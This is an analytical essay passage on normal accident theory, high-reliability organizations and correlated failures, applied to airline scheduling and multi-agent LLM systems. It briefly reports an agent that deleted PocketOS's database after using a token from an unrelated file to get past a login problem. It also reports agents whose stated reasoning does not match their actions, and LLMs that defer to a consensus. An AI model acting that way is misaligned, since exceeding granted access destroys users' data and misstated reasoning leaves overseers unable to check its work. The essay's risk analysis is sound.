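The sociologist Charles Perrow developed a more pessimistic theory after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. His *Normal Accidents* (1984, updated in 1999) attributes such accidents to a combination of two properties. The first is interactive complexity, where parts can affect each other in ways nobody planned or expected. The second is tight coupling, where processes run fast, can't be delayed, and leave little slack or room for substitutes. An optimizer that trims slack to save money therefore tightens a system's coupling.

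One of Perrow's examples is the tanker Dauntless Colocotronis, which scraped a sunken wreck in the Mississippi that some charts showed in the wrong place. The gash happened to be where a cargo tank adjoined the pump room. Oil seeped into the pump room, grew thinner in the heat, leaked past a shaft into the engine room and exploded. The crew used water hoses, which spread the oil. Later, a trained fire crew opened a door and retreated from a series of explosions. The heat had burst three almost empty gas tanks stored just inside, but the fire crew believed that the oil was producing explosive gas.

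Perrow calls such accidents "normal" because they follow from the system's properties, even if they are rare. The AWS outage of October 2025 fits this description, because two copies of a program, which AWS ran in parallel as a safeguard, each worked as designed but together erased the addresses of a database service. Perrow argues that safeguards add complexity and may create new kinds of accident. At Chernobyl, tests of a new safety system helped to cause the meltdown.

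The theory's scope is less clear. Perrow's chart lists power grids and airways as tightly coupled but mostly "linear", meaning that their parts interact in expected ways, so the theory gives no special reason to expect California's blackouts, even though they involved a pricing feature that disabled a physical check. Hopkins, in *The limits of normal accident theory*, objects that the theory applies to very few accidents and that its concepts are too vague to show which ones. Perrow also believed that better organization and technical fixes had reduced both complexity and coupling in air traffic control, so the properties that make accidents "normal" are not always permanent.

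### Three ways of failing to adapt

Woods and Branlat's 2011 chapter, *Basic Patterns in How Adaptive Systems Fail*, examines how organizations respond when conditions change. Its examples come from urban firefighting and crisis management, but all three patterns of failure it describes also appear in the scheduling and pricing cases.

| Pattern | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Decompensation | Problems keep arriving until no capacity to respond is left | IndiGo had too few pilots free for night flights when delays began to spread under the new rest rule. |
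| Working at cross-purposes | Each part adapts sensibly, but the whole gets worse | Two booksellers' pricing rules drove each other to $23.7 million. |
| Outdated behaviour | People keep relying on what worked before | Zillow allegedly kept raising its offers in the summer of 2021 while the housing market was slowing. |

Decompensation is hard to see coming because a system that is still coping looks healthy. If an airline has 20 reserve crews and each day uses three more than it gets back, it cancels no flights for six days. On the seventh day it is one crew short, and every day after that it is three short. A manager who watches only cancellations gets no warning. Bainbridge noticed that automatic controls can similarly hide a growing fault by correcting for it until it is too large to control.

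People can also come to work at cross-purposes gradually. Perrow discusses the political scientist Scott Snook's study of two American jets that shot down two friendly helicopters over northern Iraq in 1994, in perfect weather. Operations had been safe for more than three years, but fighter pilots, helicopter crews and the controllers in a radar plane had each drifted from written procedures in small ways that saved effort. Snook calls this "practical drift", and unrecorded overrides carry the same risk.

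### Can practice and culture keep such systems safe?

Another group of researchers studied organizations that had fewer accidents than Perrow's theory might suggest, including aircraft carriers and air traffic control centres. They credit constant training, spare capacity, a culture that puts safety first, and the authority of people on the spot to act. They claim that a well-run organization can compensate for its members' mistakes. *High reliability organizations* (2019) quotes the political scientist Scott Sagan, who defends them against the charge that they naively expect people to be perfectly rational. In health care, researchers cite this theory more often than Perrow's, according to PSNet's *Normal Accidents* (2019), a summary on a US government patient safety site.

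The two sides disagree about whether an organization can be both centralized and decentralized. Perrow argues that tight coupling requires immediate obedience to orders, while complexity requires operators who are free to ignore the manual and make their own diagnosis. He accepts that risky systems need both, but writes that "we could not find a way to have both". High-reliability researchers reply that practice makes the combination possible. For example, an aircraft carrier has a strict hierarchy, but a junior sailor who sees a hazard on deck can stop a landing.

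Perrow also complains that work on safety management rarely asks how much efficiency should count in a risky system, or who has the power to decide. He cites the journalist William Langewiesche, who found that air traffic controllers judged themselves mainly by how well they used scarce landing slots. In an optimizer's terms, their objective was to make good use of the slots, with safety as a constraint.

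Safety records can't easily settle the argument, because the worst accidents are rare. If accidents happen at random and on average once a decade, the chance of having none in 30 years is e⁻³, or about 5%. Thirty safe years therefore don't prove that an organization's accident rate is lower than once a decade. But Perrow's theory is also hard to refute, since it doesn't predict how often accidents should happen.

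Airline scheduling offers more chances to learn, because smaller breakdowns are common. Southwest's pilots' union counted nearly a dozen in 15 years. That frequency should favour the high-reliability approach, but the airline added the missing software function only after the largest breakdown, which supports Perrow's point about priorities.

### What LLM agents might do better

In a tightly coupled system, most substitutes have to be planned in advance, but improvisation sometimes works. At Three Mile Island, operators kept the coolant moving with two pumps not designed to cool the core. One soon failed, but the other ran for days.

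LLM agents could make improvisation easier. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, notes that agents can try different strategies and adjust them to the results. Unlike a conventional crew optimizer, an agent can read a message that no programmer foresaw, ask whether an absurd instruction is a mistake, negotiate with another company for a spare crew, and explain its plan to the person who must approve it.

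The same flexibility can connect things that nobody meant to connect. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database improvised a substitute when it used a token from an unrelated file to get past a login problem. In Perrow's terms, an LLM agent may make a system more loosely coupled but also more complex.

Bainbridge wanted operators to be able to trace how the software reached its decision. An LLM can describe its reasons in ordinary language, but the description may not match what drove the decision, so a supervisor can't check a roster just by judging whether the explanation sounds right. Reid and colleagues cite a study by Cemri and colleagues in which about a third of the failures in multi-agent systems were failures of coordination, including cases where an agent's actions didn't match its stated reasoning.

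### When copies make the same mistake

If an airline replaces ten schedulers with ten copies of one agent, the average number of errors may stay the same while the worst day gets much worse. Suppose each scheduler, human or AI, has a 10% chance of misreading a new rule, and the airline can cope with up to three bad rosters. If the human schedulers err independently, the chance of four or more bad rosters is about 1.3%. If all ten copies read the rule the same way, there is a 10% chance that every roster is bad.

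Shared errors also weaken checking. If two checkers each miss a share p of faulty plans, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, then:

> chance that both miss a fault = p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)

If each checker misses 5% of faulty plans, two checkers whose misses are independent let through 25 of every 10,000. If their misses have a correlation of 0.5, they let through about 260. Two identical checkers let through 500, as many as one checker alone.

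People who learn a rule from the same manual can share a misreading, so Reid and colleagues slightly overstate their case when they argue that such failures have no equivalent in a workforce of independent-minded employees. The risk is not new in software either. In 2014, a single fault at RepricerExpress cut many sellers' prices at once. Shared errors are therefore a stronger objection to replacing people with agents than to replacing an optimizer with agents.

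Using several different models should reduce the correlation, but it may not if the models discuss the case first. Reid and colleagues warn that LLMs trained to be agreeable tend to defer to a consensus instead of checking it. Collecting each model's answer before showing it the others' would be safer.

### When the same agent gives different answers

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people, such as counting the coffee mugs without steam in a picture. The questions come in groups of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. When they had to succeed consistently across repeated tries and variants, their average fell to 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. Yet each of the five could solve at least one question in every group, so they mostly had the ability but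 didn't use it reliably.

Probability alone would produce much of the drop. Four independent answers that are each 97% likely to be right will all be right only 89% of the time. The drop still matters to a company whose agent makes hundreds of decisions a day, because at 97% each, the chance of getting 100 decisions in a row right is less than 5%.

The test probably overstates the problem for scheduling. Kelly and colleagues built it from questions that at least one model had already got wrong, and 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception, which an agent reading crew records seldom needs. But each question requires only one reply, whereas an agent takes many steps. Rabanser and colleagues found low consistency on agent tasks too.

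*Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) distinguishes variation between runs of the same prompt from variation between prompts that differ only in irrelevant details. An airline can measure variation between runs by repeating the same request many times. Variation between prompts is harder to measure, because nobody can list all the ways a dispatcher might phrase a request during a storm.

### Predictions about cascading failures

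The Gradient Institute, an Australian research organization, has written two reports on systems of several agents. Its 2025 report, *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, argues that one agent's error can spread or grow as others act on it, and that checking each agent separately will miss failures that arise when they interact. The 2026 report by Reid and colleagues extends this argument to agents belonging to different companies. Four people worked on both reports, and the second cites the first for the claim that agents with shared blind spots correct fewer errors, so their agreement on this point counts as one opinion.

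Some of what the 2026 report says about cascades rests on observation and some on argument:

| Statement | Basis |
|---|---|
| Companies rarely connect agents on purpose | Interviews with selected companies, mid-2026 |
| A flawed first plan was the best predictor of failure, and later agents corrected few errors | An experiment by Barrak with a planner, an executor and a critic |
| A failure can spread faster than people can intervene | Argument from the speed of agents |
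| One flaw can cause many failures at once | Argument from the shared design of copies |

Most of the customer-facing systems that Reid and colleagues heard about carry little risk of a cascade. Often only one agent is active at a time, and it passes the whole original request to the next. The main exception is coding agents, which may start several others to work in parallel. The predictions therefore mostly concern systems that companies have not built yet.

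Barrak's result suggests where to improve such systems first. Suppose a planner makes a bad plan 10% of the time, and each of three later agents catches 10% of the bad plans that reach it:

> chance that a bad plan survives = 10% × 0.9³ ≈ 7.3%

Doubling the share that each later agent catches lowers this to 5.1%. Halving the planner's error rate lowers it to 3.6%.

The argument about speed is plausible because conventional software already acts faster than its supervisors can respond, as the AWS outage showed. Bainbridge considered the same problem in 1983 and concluded that if a process can fail within seconds, only a reliable automatic response will help. She argued that people should not build the process if they cannot provide such a response and the consequences of failure are unacceptable.

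To limit errors that spread through misunderstandings, Reid and colleagues recommend that agents exchange forms with named fields instead of free text. In their invented example, a contractor asks a company's assistant for a trip to Sydney, and the assistant passes on a sentence that doesn't mention the departure airport. The booking agent assumes the traveller is an executive at head office and books a business-class seat from the wrong city. With a form, the empty fields would have made the booking agent ask for the missing details before booking.

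But a form has no place for what its designer didn't foresee. Texas's grid operator had this problem in 2021, when its pricing software had no field for disconnected customers. If agents exchange only forms, they lose much of their ability to pass on unexpected news, such as a reserve crew leaving for another airport. A free-text note attached to the form would preserve the news, but the next agent could misread it.
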